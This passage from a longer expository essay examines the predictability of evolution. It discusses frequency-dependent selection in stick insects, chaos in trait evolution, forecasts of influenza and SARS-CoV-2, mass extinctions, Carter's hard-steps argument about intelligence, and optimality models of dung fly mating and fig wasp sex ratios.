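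A single site might be unrepresentative, so Nosil, de Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild*, examined ten sites, each with at least a decade of usable records. For each site they calculated D, which measures how the yearly change in the striped form's frequency depends on the frequency itself. D is negative if high frequencies tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. It was negative at all ten sites, averaging −0.48.

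A negative D is weak evidence on its own, because random scatter around a fixed average also tends to put a lower value after an unusually high one. The team's second field experiment is more convincing. They released striped insects at frequencies from 5% to 95%, in steps of five percentage points, and the relative survival of the striped form fell steadily as it became more common. They calculated from these results that the two forms should balance when 75% of the insects are striped, and the actual average on that host plant was 70%.

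But if this pressure were the only one, the fluctuations would die out. With D at −0.48, a population 10 percentage points above its balance would be about 5 points above it a year later and less than 1 point after four years. The real fluctuations did not appear to shrink, so something keeps pushing the populations away from their balance. Genetic drift is too weak to explain this, since the observed changes were 1.3 to 2.7 times as large as those in simulations with drift. The team suspect other forms of selection, along with some movement between neighbouring populations. They can forecast a population's return to its balance much better than the disturbances that push it away.

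Nosil's team also warned in 2018 that such a system can be a poor guide to the distant future, because a population that keeps returning to the same state will change substantially only if something pushes it past a tipping point. The records also start with both forms already present. A related species, *Timema podura*, lives on the same kinds of shrub but split from *T. cristinae* millions of years ago. On the needle-leaved shrub it evolved a dark form instead of a striped one, even though striped *T. cristinae* survived better there than dark ones in an experiment. *T. podura* lacks at least one of the large DNA rearrangements associated with the stripe, so the necessary mutations may never have arisen or spread in it. The researchers have not ruled out that its different habitat is the cause. Either way, being able to forecast very accurately how common the stripe will be over ten years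 does little to help us predict whether a stripe will evolve in the first place.

### Ignorance and randomness

*Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution* (Nosil, Flaxman and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two reasons why forecasts fail. "Data limits" arise when selection follows causes that biologists could in principle measure but don't yet know enough about. "Random limits" come from mutation and genetic drift, and would remain even if biologists knew everything about selection.

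The finch forecasts are limited mostly by missing data. Biologists understand quite well how the available seeds drive selection on beaks, but they cannot predict the droughts that determine which seeds will be available. Better climate models and records of seed supply might improve the forecasts, though adding rainfall improved them only slightly. The researchers suggest that only extreme droughts may matter much, and that the relevant data were missing from the period their forecasts used.

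Chance limits forecasts more in smaller populations. Biologists have estimated from changes across the genome that a local *T. cristinae* population drifts like an ideal population of about 110 insects. At that size, drift alone would typically change the frequency of a variant at 50% by about 3.4 percentage points in one generation (√(0.25/220)). Without selection to pull it back, the typical change after ten generations would be about 10 points. More data on weather or birds would not reduce this error.

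Some environments would make evolution unpredictable even if drift were negligible. *Frequency dependence and the predictability of evolution in a changing environment* simulated selection that varied at random, independently in each generation. When common types had no tendency to lose their advantage, predictability over one generation was zero. In nature, conditions often persist from one year to the next, which allows some prediction while they last.

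### When small errors grow

A forecast can also fail in a constant environment with no randomness at all. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in its starting point grow until they swamp the forecast. Weather is the familiar case. The growth rate is the Lyapunov exponent, λ. If two copies of the system start a small distance δ₀ apart, their distance after time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt).

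The forecast fails when its error δ reaches Δ, the largest error one can tolerate, which happens after a time of ln(Δ/δ₀)/λ. If λ is 0.1 per generation, the tolerable error is 1 mm and the initial error δ₀ is 0.1 mm, the forecast lasts about 23 generations. Cutting the initial error a hundredfold adds ln(100)/λ, or about 46 generations, for a total of 69. Another hundredfold cut adds only another 46. If the initial error comes from sampling, each hundredfold cut requires 10,000 times as many measurements, because sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

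Ispolatov and Doebeli (2013), in *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolution*, asked how common chaos would be in evolving traits. Their model describes one species whose members compete with each other. How well an individual does depends on its own traits and on those of its competitors, so each evolutionary change alters the selection that follows. With d traits, trait i changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ bᵢⱼxⱼ + Σⱼₖ aᵢⱼₖxⱼxₖ − xᵢ³.

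The numbers a and b describe how the traits jointly affect competition, and the last term pulls extreme values back. Ispolatov and Doebeli drew a and b at random 50 times for each number of traits, ran the equation from several starting points, and measured λ. Chaos became frequent at about 15 traits and was the most common result from about 35. Above 75, almost every run was chaotic. When traits did not interact, the population always settled at an equilibrium.

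Any one equilibrium is less likely to be stable when more traits are evolving, because selection must pull the population back in every direction in which it might stray. As a rough calculation, if each direction has an independent 85% chance of meeting this condition, an equilibrium with 10 directions has about a 20% chance of being stable. With 75 directions, the chance is about five in a million. This does not give the probability of chaos, because the system has many equilibria, but the simulations show the same trend.

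In the model's chaotic runs, selection alone drives every change, yet with enough traits the population eventually wanders through most of the available range. This suggests that a well-adapted species need not be near an optimum. The model also makes it harder to separate ignorance from randomness. Nosil and colleagues count chaos as a data limit, since exact knowledge would in principle remove it. But Ispolatov and Doebeli point out that whether a particular mutation happens at a particular moment is truly random. In a chaotic system that small difference can later become a large one, so better data would delay the forecast's failure but not prevent it.

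How much of this applies to real organisms depends on how many traits affect competition and how strongly they interact. Ispolatov and Doebeli think both are often high, but acknowledge that there is little direct data. They justify using random coefficients by arguing that any competition model confined to a limited range of traits will have roughly this form. That does not show that real coefficients resemble random ones, and organisms whose traits interact only in small groups might be far more stable. A later model from the same research programme, described in *Diversity and coevolutionary dynamics in high-dimensional phenotype spaces* (2017), allowed species to split. With few traits, evolution was often simple when there were few species, frequently complex at intermediate diversity, and simple again when there were many species. A community of many species might therefore settle into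 a stable state even if one species evolving alone would not.

A forecast for a single trait may also stay accurate longer than one for the whole organism. In one run with 150 traits, two populations that started out nearly identical followed almost the same path in two of the traits for a long time, although they were already diverging in others.

Most evidence of chaos in real populations concerns their size. Ecologists found signs of chaos in about a third of 172 long records of population size, including most of the plankton records but only 16% of the mammal records. *Differences in initial abundances reveal divergent dynamic structures in Gause's predator–prey experiments* reports signs of chaos even in a laboratory system with one predator and one prey species, where replicates that started out similar often diverged quickly. But a population's size can fluctuate chaotically while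 its inherited traits stay the same.

In an experiment closer to evolution itself, Ascensao, Lok and Hallatschek (2024, *Asynchronous abundance fluctuations can drive giant genotype frequency fluctuations*) mixed two types of *E. coli* that had coexisted in Lenski's long-term experiment, then split the mixture into eight identical cultures. After one day's growth, the proportions of the two types differed more between cultures than drift would predict, and the differences accumulated over the following days. When the team followed other cultures through one day, the differences grew exponentially from about the seventh hour, as one would expect from chaos. Another pair of types showed no such effect. The researchers say their findings suggest chaos, but the experiment lasted only days and each mixture contained only two existing types. Chaos in the long-run evolution of traits, as Ispolatov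 and Doebeli describe it, has so far been found only in models.

### Forecasting viruses

Influenza is the best-known case of people acting on evolutionary forecasts. The seasonal virus A/H3N2 keeps changing haemagglutinin, the surface protein that many protective antibodies recognise. Vaccine makers need months to produce doses, so the World Health Organization recommends strains in February for the following northern winter.

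Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig proposed a way to forecast the next season's viruses in *A predictive fitness model for influenza* (2014). They estimated each strain's fitness from its haemagglutinin sequence. Changes where antibodies bind raise the estimate, because they help the strain infect people who are immune to earlier strains. Changes elsewhere in the protein lower it, because they tend to be harmful. If a strain has frequency x and fitness f, its descendants' predicted share a year later is proportional to xe^f. For example, if a strain at 20% has a fitness of 1 and the other 80% of viruses have a fitness of 0, the strain's predicted share is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.80), or about 40%.

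This calculation can rank only strains that already exist. A mutation that appears after the forecast can produce a fitter competitor, and immunity builds up in people as a strain spreads, which reduces its advantage. These problems can be serious. In *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses* (2021), Pierre Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether an amino acid change in H3N2 would take over was how common it already was, as one would expect of a mutation with no effect on fitness. Most other information they tested, including whether the change was at a known antibody-binding site, added little.

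Shorter forecasts are more accurate. In *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency* (2024), Eslam Abousamra, Marlin Figgins and Trevor Bedford tested models that use recent sequences to estimate each COVID-19 variant's growth advantage and project it forward. They report that forecasts of variant frequency 30 days ahead were off by about 6 percentage points on average in countries with good sequencing. Like the breeder's equation, these models work from selection that biologists have already observed. A variant's advantage usually changes little over a month, but over a year the virus may have new mutations and many more people may be immune to the variant that was spreading fastest.

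## Mass extinctions, one-time innovations and human-level intelligence

Droughts reach Daphne Major every few years, so selection there can repeatedly favour the finches that survive them. Asteroid impacts like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs are too rare for selection to prepare species for, but a forecast covering millions of years has to allow for them. It also has to allow for innovations that may have evolved only once, and a single case is a poor guide to how likely they were.

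### Stresses too rare for selection

Raup (1995), in *The Role of Extinction in Evolution*, suggested that selection can make most species resistant to any stress that occurs often enough. Many trees survive forest fires, for example, presumably because fires were common in their past. The recent ice ages also fit this idea, as they changed the climate greatly but wiped out few species apart from large mammals and some birds. Most species could probably already tolerate the changes or could move. Raup inferred that a widespread, successful species usually dies out because of a stress that comes too rarely for selection to act on and too suddenly for the species to adapt or escape.

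Raup estimated from the fossil record that an event killing at least 10% of species happens about once every million years, one killing 30% every 10 million years, and one killing 65% every 100 million years. He put the average lifetime of a species at about 4 million years, so only about one species in 25 would ever face an event that kills 65%. To persist, a defence against such an event would also have to lower fitness very little in ordinary times. If a trait would save animals from an asteroid but lowered their fitness by 0.1% between impacts, its frequency relative to the alternative would fall by a factor of about 22,000 (e¹⁰) over 10,000 generations without one. Survivors must therefore rely mostly on traits that evolved for other reasons.

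Jablonski (2005), in *Mass extinctions and macroevolution*, compared the traits that protect marine animals in normal times with those that protect them in mass extinctions. In the 140 million years before the asteroid, genera of filter-feeding clams that live buried in the seabed lasted longer than genera that live on its surface, and their median durations differed by 50%. In each of the last three mass extinctions, the two groups suffered about equally. Genera with many widespread species also tended to last longer in normal times, but had no such advantage when the asteroid struck.

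Survival was still not the pure lottery Gould imagined. *Identifying the most surprising victims of mass extinction events* notes that extinctions rarely fit a model in which every group has the same chance of dying out. Jablonski found that one trait, a wide geographic range for the genus as a whole, helped most groups he examined, even if each species in the genus lived in a small area. A likely reason is that a refuge anywhere in the range could save the genus. *Selectivity of mass extinctions* adds that a wide range gave much less protection in mass extinctions than in normal times. Jablonski uses Raup's term "nonconstructive selectivity" for this pattern, in which survival has causes but they have little to do with what selection was favouring beforehand.

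Mass extinctions can interrupt convergence without ending it. Before the end-Cretaceous asteroid impact, many snail lineages and five of the 14 orders of sea urchins had separately evolved larvae that do not feed on plankton. Larval type did not affect survival in the extinction, and afterwards at least three more orders of sea urchins evolved the same kind of larva. Reefs have also returned after several collapses, but Raup notes that the main builders changed each time, from algae and sponges to extinct molluscs and various corals. Someone before a collapse could reasonably have predicted that reefs would return, but would have had little idea what would build them.

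### The asteroid and the dinosaurs

The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago was about 10 km wide. According to *Dinosaur diversification rates were not in decline prior to the K-Pg boundary*, dust and debris encircled the planet and cooled it by up to 10°C for decades. All dinosaurs except birds died out.

Raup cites the palaeontologist William Clemens's count of 117 genera of land and freshwater vertebrates in western North America. Fifty of them, or 43%, disappeared at about this time, including all 22 genera of dinosaurs. If every genus had had the same 43% chance of dying out, the probability of losing all 22 would have been about one in 100 million, so dinosaurs must have shared some weakness. Mammals lost eight of their 24 genera, but these numbers are too small to show that mammals did better than average.

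It is hard to tell which traits saved the survivors. Among four-limbed animals, small bodies, freshwater habitats, large populations, wide ranges and a diet based on dead matter tend to occur together. Jablonski warns that any one of these could appear to have helped only because it accompanied another that did. In the sea, resting stages may have helped some plankton wait out the worst conditions.

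Palaeontologists also disagree about whether dinosaurs were already in decline when the asteroid hit. If they were, the asteroid may have mattered less, because mammals might eventually have taken over much of the land anyway. Condamine, Guinot and colleagues (2021), in *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact*, modelled the origin and extinction of species in six dinosaur families. They found a decline from about 76 million years ago, which they linked to a cooling climate and a loss of plant-eating species. But *Mechanistic phylodynamic models do not provide conclusive evidence*, which uses family trees, finds no firm support for a decline.

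Whether studies find that dinosaurs were declining before their extinction depends heavily on the method. *The spatiotemporal distribution of Mesozoic dinosaur diversity* explains that studies which take the fossil record at face value usually find a gradual decline, while most that correct for uneven fossil collecting find little sign of one. Reconstructions of the rates at which species formed and died out typically show a decline, though some do not. Much of the detailed evidence also comes from North America, which may not represent the rest of the world.

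Even a real decline would not show that dinosaurs were about to disappear, because a group can lose species for ten million years and then recover. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson pointed out in 1944 that mammals had lived alongside dinosaurs for a long time without thriving, and that large land mammals diversified only after the dinosaurs had gone. This makes it likely that the asteroid changed which animals dominated the land, whatever the trend beforehand. A later section discusses whether such groups replace one another through competition.

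### Innovations that seem to have evolved once

Biologists often assume that an innovation that evolved only once was improbable. *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (Vermeij, 2006) questioned this by comparing 23 innovations reputed to be unique, such as the genetic code, sex and feathers, with 55 that had evolved repeatedly, such as eyes and venom injection. According to Live Science, Vermeij found that most of the unique ones were more than half a billion years old, with human language as the exception, while many of the repeated ones were much younger. He argued that the older innovations look unique because evidence of their other origins has disappeared.

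Many lineages that evolve something new never grow beyond a few species. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) report in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that Vermeij looked at groups that had separately evolved recent innovations, such as a shell tooth that some predatory snails use. He found that between 50% and 75% of the groups with a fossil record had five or fewer species. Small groups can easily die out and leave no trace. Suppose an innovation evolved five times, and each lineage had a 20% chance of leaving living descendants. If at least one did, there would be about a 61% chance that only one did, in which case the innovation would look unique to biologists today.

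Chloroplasts, the parts of plant and algal cells that carry out photosynthesis, are an example of a supposedly unique innovation that happened twice. They descend from bacteria that a larger cell took in more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired a similar structure from a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. Researchers know of just three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* and more than 500,000 species of land plants. If these amoebae had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised them as a second origin.

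Lost records could therefore explain why old innovations look unique, but they are not evidence that any particular innovation evolved more than once. Another possible cause of the age pattern is that the first lineage to evolve something useful takes up the available resources and leaves no room for later ones, and older innovations have had longer to do this. Biologists call this first-arrival advantage a priority effect.

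Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff examined this possibility for phototrophy, the ability to live off light, in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (2026). Phototrophy has evolved only twice. One system uses chlorophyll and large protein complexes, and extracts a lot of energy from each photon, or particle of light. The other uses a pigment called retinal in a single small protein. It extracts less energy per photon but can deliver more per unit of protein in bright light. In their model, chlorophyll does better below about 186 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, roughly a tenth of full sunlight, and retinal does better above that. This is close to the level at which retinal becomes unusually common in the ocean. At any light level, a new system would start out less efficient than at least one of the existing two, so it would probably fail.

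The model explains why a third system would struggle to compete, though nobody has found evidence that one ever arose and was outcompeted. An innovation can also destroy the conditions in which it began. Life probably started without oxygen, and photosynthesis later added oxygen to the air, which would prevent life from starting again in the same way. In either case, we can infer little about how difficult the first origin was from the lack of a second, but we might learn more from how long the first took to occur.

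### Carter's hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter used timing to argue that intelligent life is rare. The Sun should shine steadily for about 10 billion years, and humans appeared roughly halfway through. Carter reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. He thought the usual time was unrelated to the Sun's lifetime, so it would be a strange coincidence if the two matched. He therefore concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star's lifetime allows, so most planets never produce it and the few that do tend to produce it late.

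Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, attributes this difficulty to a few hard steps that are necessary but unlikely to happen in the time available. He compares them to throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, and step i has a very small chance λᵢ of happening each year once the previous step is complete. The chance of completing all n steps by time t is approximately

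P(t) = λ₁λ₂…λₙ tⁿ / n!

Now consider only the rare planets that finish within the habitable window, T. The share of them that have finished by time t is P(t)/P(T), or (t/T)ⁿ. The rates cancel, so it does not matter whether a step would take ten billion years on average or ten trillion. The average finishing time is nT/(n+1), which leaves an expected

T/(n+1)

before the window closes. The same reasoning puts step r at an average time of rT/(n+1), so the steps should be evenly spaced on average.

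If the window is 10 billion years long and half of it is left, the number of steps, n, is 1. Later climate models suggested that the Sun will make the Earth too hot for complex life in about a billion years. If the window is 5 billion years long and 1 billion remain, then 5/(n+1) = 1 and n is 4. Carter, using a window of nearly 6 billion years, estimated between four and eight steps and preferred five or six.

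This estimate is very uncertain because individual planets would differ widely from the average. If humans arrived 80% of the way through the window, that timing is only about twice as likely with four steps as with one, and it is also more likely with ten steps than with one.

Supporters of the argument also point to the spacing of major events. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), animals, and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is two or three times the shortest. But this is more regular than we would expect from the model. If five steps fell at random, the longest gap would be no more than three times the shortest only about 10% of the time. Researchers also chose the candidates partly because they were well spread out,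 so their spacing is weak evidence for the model.

### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps and that humans arrived late because conditions on Earth could not support them earlier. They estimate that people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and that open fires need about 88%. The atmosphere reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through Earth's history to date. Complex cells and animals also need some oxygen, and the air had almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago.

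If the window opened 400 million years ago and has 1 billion years left, it is 1.4 billion years long, and Carter's formula gives an n of only 0.4. The timing would then no longer suggest that any hard steps were needed after the window opened.

Living things produced the oxygen, however, so if photosynthesis that releases oxygen was itself a hard step, the window opened late partly by luck. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that their alternative works only if changes such as the rise of oxygen were likely to happen in time, and they don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Oxygen also cannot explain why no technological species appeared during most of the last 400 million years.

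Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two ideas. He adds periods in which the next step is impossible because the planet is still changing, such as the long wait between the first oxygen-producing bacteria and an atmosphere with oxygen in it. If these delays add up to Δ, the expected time left becomes

(T − Δ)/(n + 1).

The estimated number of hard steps, n, is 4 if the window is 5.7 billion years, 1.14 billion of them remain and there are no delays. Delays totalling 1.5 billion years reduce n to about 2.7. Watson's preferred hard steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and the human combination of abilities. His version seems the most plausible of the three because it allows for slow changes that certainly happened, but its estimate depends on a rough figure for the delays and on evidence from the same single planet.

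### Many clever animals, one technological species

Whether human-like intelligence was bound to evolve depends on what counts as human-like. Many animals solve problems, learn and use tools. Birds and mammals have evolved separately for more than 300 million years and their brains are organised very differently, but Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, note that they share much of their behaviour, including ways of learning and making decisions. Crows use tools, and dolphins have complex communication and social lives. Octopuses also use tools, although their last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny marine worm, so they are especially good evidence that problem-solving can evolve again from a very different start. The intelligence of apes is weaker evidence because we inherited much of ours from the same ancestors.

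Humans also have cumulative technology, meaning that each generation improves on the inventions of earlier ones. Mills and colleagues find nearly all the component abilities in other species, including passing on learned behaviour. But only humans and their close extinct relatives are known to have combined them in a way that led to the use of fire, complex tools and eventually industry. The fact that each ability evolved separately doesn't show that the combination is likely. If five abilities each had an independent 30% chance of evolving in a lineage, all five would occur together in about one lineage in 400.

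Simpson argued in his 1964 article *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* that human-like beings are very unlikely to exist elsewhere, because humans resulted from a long and particular series of causes. Conway Morris thinks convergence makes something like human intelligence close to inevitable on a suitable planet, though he suspects such planets are very rare. The philosopher Russell Powell accepts that complex minds have evolved repeatedly, but sees much less reason to expect human-like cumulative culture.

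The two explanations for unique innovations work poorly for human language and technology. Vermeij believed that human language was such a good idea that it would evolve again, according to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*. But language is recent, so lost records can't easily explain its uniqueness. Humans' takeover of the planet may have prevented other species from developing technology, and humans may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction. But humans could not have blocked other species before they existed, which leaves hundreds of millions of years with large land animals and no known technology. Mills and colleagues add that traces of a much older industrial civilisation might be hard to recognise today, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that one existed.

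Isolated lands offer another test, which the astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver has used to argue that human-like intelligence is not a convergent feature of evolution. Australia, New Zealand, Madagascar and South America were each cut off for tens of millions of years, and none of them produced a technological species, although Madagascar and South America had primates for most of that time. If each land had an independent 50% chance of producing such a species, the chance that none would do so is about 6%. If each had a 20% chance, it is about 41%. The result is therefore strong evidence against near-inevitability over such periods, but it is consistent with a moderate chance. The test is also imperfect because these lands were smaller than Africa and Eurasia and had fewer kinds of animals.

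### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Intelligence evolved on Earth, but that alone does not show that it was fairly likely to evolve. Only intelligent beings can ask how likely intelligence is, so everyone who asks will find that it evolved on their own planet. This effect is called observer selection. Suppose there are two universes, each with a vast number of habitable planets, and intelligence evolves on one planet in ten in the first and one in a billion in the second. Observers in both universes would find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so they could not tell from that fact alone which universe they live in.

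The argument depends on there being many planets. If the Earth were the only habitable planet there had ever been, our existence would be good evidence that intelligence was not extremely unlikely. Philosophers also disagree about whether existing at all should make us favour theories with more observers. If it should, our existence would be evidence that intelligence is common, but only because of this disputed rule.

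Observer selection also affects how we read the fossil record, because every step that humans needed must have happened on Earth, however improbable it was. Some researchers infer from life's early appearance here that it starts easily, but if intelligence takes several hard steps, observers will usually find that the first one happened early on their planet. With four such steps in a 5-billion-year window, the first occurs on average 1 billion years after the start on planets where observers evolve, even if the origin of life is extremely rare.

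Lineages outside our own ancestry give much less biased evidence of what evolution tends to do, because we would be here whether or not octopuses could use tools or Madagascar had produced a technological lemur.

Other planets would provide even better evidence, and astronomers may soon be able to analyse the atmospheres of rocky planets around other stars. If the alternative that Mills and colleagues propose is right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson predicts they will be so rare that we will almost certainly not find one. He warns that some chemical reactions can produce oxygen without life, so astronomers should also look for gases such as methane, which would soon disappear from an oxygen-rich atmosphere unless something kept replacing them.

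## How adaptationists predict traits, and where the method fails

Some biologists predict ordinary traits, such as how long an animal mates or how many sons it has, by working out what natural selection would favour. They rely on adaptationism, the view or method that treats selection as the main explanation of traits. Biologists have far more cases to check for these traits than for human-like intelligence.

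Adaptationists' most exact tool is the optimality model, which predicts that a trait will be the best available solution to a problem. The modeller lists the options open to the organism and chooses a payoff, a measurable stand-in for fitness such as eggs fertilised per hour. The modeller then adds limits, such as the time it takes to find a mate. The model predicts the option with the highest payoff within those limits, and the modeller compares this prediction with what real animals do. The animals don't have to calculate anything, because the model assumes that selection has already removed those that did worse.

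### How long a dung fly should mate

Male yellow dung flies wait around fresh cow pats for females, which come there to lay eggs. A female has often mated before, and the longer a new male copulates with her, the more of the earlier sperm he displaces. But the gains shrink as time passes, and a male who stays too long loses time he could spend finding the next female. In the 1970s the biologist Geoff Parker treated this as an optimality problem. The options are copulation times, t, and the payoff is the share of a clutch that the male fertilises per minute. The main limit is the time T that he spends searching for each female and guarding her while she lays. If he fertilises a share g(t) of her eggs, the best t is the one that maximises

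g(t) / (T + t).

Parker put T at about 156 minutes. Suppose g(t) is 1 − e^(−0.0635t), a curve that rises steeply and then levels off. A male who stops after 20 minutes fertilises 72% of the eggs, or 0.41% of a clutch per minute over the whole cycle. After 80 minutes he fertilises 99%, but the cycle is so long that the rate is only 0.42%. The rate is highest, at 0.47%, if he stops after 41 minutes.

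Parker's own simple calculation also predicted 41 minutes, close to the average of about 36 for real males. The model may leave out some drawback of mating, but the gap may also matter little to the flies, because the payoff barely changes near its peak. In the illustration, a male that stops at 36 minutes does only 0.5% worse than one that stops at the best time. The philosopher Elliott Sober notes that many biologists took the model seriously even though Parker offered no evidence of a gene for copulation time.

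### How many sons a wasp should have

The best ratio of sons to daughters for a parent to produce depends on what other parents do, whereas Parker's calculation takes the search time as given, so one male's best choice does not depend on other males. The geneticist Ronald Fisher explained in 1930 why most animals have about as many sons as daughters. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so when males are rare, the average male has more offspring than the average female, and parents who produce extra sons have more grandchildren. The advantage disappears as males become common. This is frequency-dependent selection, which also acts on the stick insects' stripe.

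Fisher's reasoning assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton pointed out that in many small wasps, the young mate where they hatch, and only the mated daughters fly off to lay eggs elsewhere. A mother's sons therefore compete largely with each other, which Hamilton called local mate competition, so she gains little from extra sons. She can also control the sex of her young, because fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons.

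Suppose two mothers each lay 20 eggs in the same place, and the second has 5 sons and 15 daughters. If every male has an equal chance of mating, the first mother's success is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons mate with.

| Her sons | Her daughters | Females her sons mate with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 9.4 | 27.4 |
| 5 | 15 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

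Her best choice is five sons, the same as the second mother's. Biologists call this an evolutionarily stable strategy because no alternative does better once nearly everyone follows it.

For n mothers with equal broods, let one mother's share of sons be x and everyone else's r. Her success is proportional to

(1 − x) + x[(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − r)] / [x + (n − 1)r].

At the stable share, she gains nothing by making x slightly larger or smaller than r. Setting the derivative to zero at x = r gives 1 − 2r − 1/n = 0, so

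r = (n − 1)/2n.

The formula gives a share of sons of 0.25 for two mothers, 0.4 for five and almost 0.5 for a large number. For a lone mother it gives zero, which Hamilton took to mean just enough sons to mate with all her daughters. Inbreeding lowers the share in wasps because it makes daughters, but not sons, more closely related to their mothers. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, give the correction as a factor of (1 + F)/(1 + 2F), where F measures inbreeding. If F is 0.2, the share for two mothers falls from 0.25 to about 0.21.

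Fig wasps are convenient for testing this because the mothers crawl into a fig, lay their eggs and die there, so researchers can count both them and their offspring. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* reports that the share of males rises with the number of mothers in every fig species studied so far. The share is typically about 10% with one mother, 25% with two and 40% with four (the formula gives 37.5%), and it levels off around 50%. *Beyond sex allocation*, a review of parasitoid wasps, whose young feed on other insects, credits Hamilton's theory with "enormous predictive success".

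The wasps may follow a much simpler rule than the formula suggests. Females lay most of their male eggs early, and each lays fewer eggs when other females are in the fig. A mother who always laid 18 sons first and then switched to daughters would produce 10% sons in a brood of 180, 25% in a brood of 72 and 40% in a brood of 45. She would match the pattern without responding to the number of rivals.

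Greeff and Kjellberg think biologists have exaggerated how closely fig wasps fit the theory. They calculated a mother's fitness when the others in the population produce equal numbers of sons and daughters and the inbreeding coefficient, F, is 0.2. A mother alone in a fig has 80% higher fitness with 10% sons than with half sons. If she always produces about 21% sons, however many rivals she has, she still gains 57% when alone. Most of the benefit comes from having few sons, and adjusting the share to each fig adds much less. Because brood sizes and rivals' choices also vary, Greeff and Kjellberg expect selection to produce a clear female bias but not one exact ratio.

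Real broods can also depart from the best ratio because of limits that the model omits. In the parasitoid wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, for example, mothers who run short of sperm have too many sons (Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues 2022, *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp*).

### The hawkmoth and the mole-rat

Some adaptationist predictions give no numbers but are impressive because they describe something nobody has seen yet. In 1862 Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar that held nectar only at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 cm long. He predicted that the island had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. In 1903 Walter Rothschild and Karl Jordan described a Madagascan hawkmoth with a suitable tongue, and in the 1990s researchers reported it feeding from the orchid.

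The biologist Richard Alexander made a similar prediction in lectures in the mid-1970s. Termites, ants and some other insects are eusocial, meaning that a few individuals breed and the rest help them. Biologists knew of no vertebrate that lived this way. Alexander reasoned from termites that helpers would need a safe, expandable nest that contained the colony's food. A eusocial vertebrate might therefore be a tropical rodent that burrowed in hard soil and ate large tubers. After one lecture, a mammalogist told him that this described the naked mole-rat of East Africa. Jennifer Jarvis, who was already studying the species, reported in 1981 that each colony had a single breeding female.

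Both successes depended on a good deal of prior knowledge. Darwin had the flower in front of him, so he could be fairly sure that something pollinated it. Alexander worked out the conditions under which eusociality could evolve in a vertebrate, but he did not establish that it would, and several other burrowing rodents live alone.

These two predictions are also famous because they came true, and nobody kept a list of the ones that failed. If biologists had made 40 predictions, each with only a 5% chance of being right, there would be about a 60% chance that at least two succeeded. These two were specific enough to have had low odds in advance, so they are better evidence than this example suggests, but we can't calculate a success rate from them.

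Sex ratios are stronger evidence because biologists have tested the theory in many species and published some of its failures. Hamilton's formula predicts that the female bias in a brood should shrink as more mothers lay together. Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues (2023), in *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition*, discuss *Sclerodermus* wasps, whose broods remain overwhelmingly female even with many mothers. An earlier explanation, that the mothers cooperate, accounted for the direction of the bias but not its size. Lehtonen and colleagues propose instead that a few dominant mothers produce most of the sons and suppress those of the others.

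### The spandrels critique

Replacing a failed adaptive explanation with another can be good science if the new one could also be shown to be wrong. Gould and Lewontin (1979) argued in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* that in practice it often can't be. The title refers to the basilica of San Marco in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches with tapering triangular spaces between them, which they called spandrels. Putting a dome on arches creates these spaces, and artists then filled each one with a mosaic. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made for them.

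Gould and Lewontin thought many traits were by-products of this kind. Some clams and other molluscs have V-shaped patterns in their shells. In some species the pattern is coloured but invisible in life, because the animals live buried or under an opaque outer layer. The pattern probably comes from the way the shell grows. It is useful in a few species, including a flattened clam whose translucent triangles let light through to the algae living inside it. Someone who studied only that clam might conclude that the pattern evolved to light the algae.

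Gould and Lewontin also objected to dividing organisms into separate traits and explaining each one. The human chin, for example, results from how two parts of the jaw grow, so there may be no separate reason for it. Ancestry and development limit what can change. They noted that humans are not optimally built for walking upright, because so much of the body plan evolved for walking on four legs. Adaptationists recognise trade-offs between parts, but Gould and Lewontin complained that adaptationists then assume the compromise is the best possible one, and so count every imperfection as further evidence of selection.

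Genetic drift is another alternative, because it can make a harmful variant universal if Ns, the population size multiplied by the variant's disadvantage, is about 1 or less. When many genes affect a trait, selection on each is usually weak. If a 1% disadvantage is spread evenly over 100 genes, each accounts for 0.01%. In a population of 1,000, Ns is then 0.1, so drift largely determines which variants spread.

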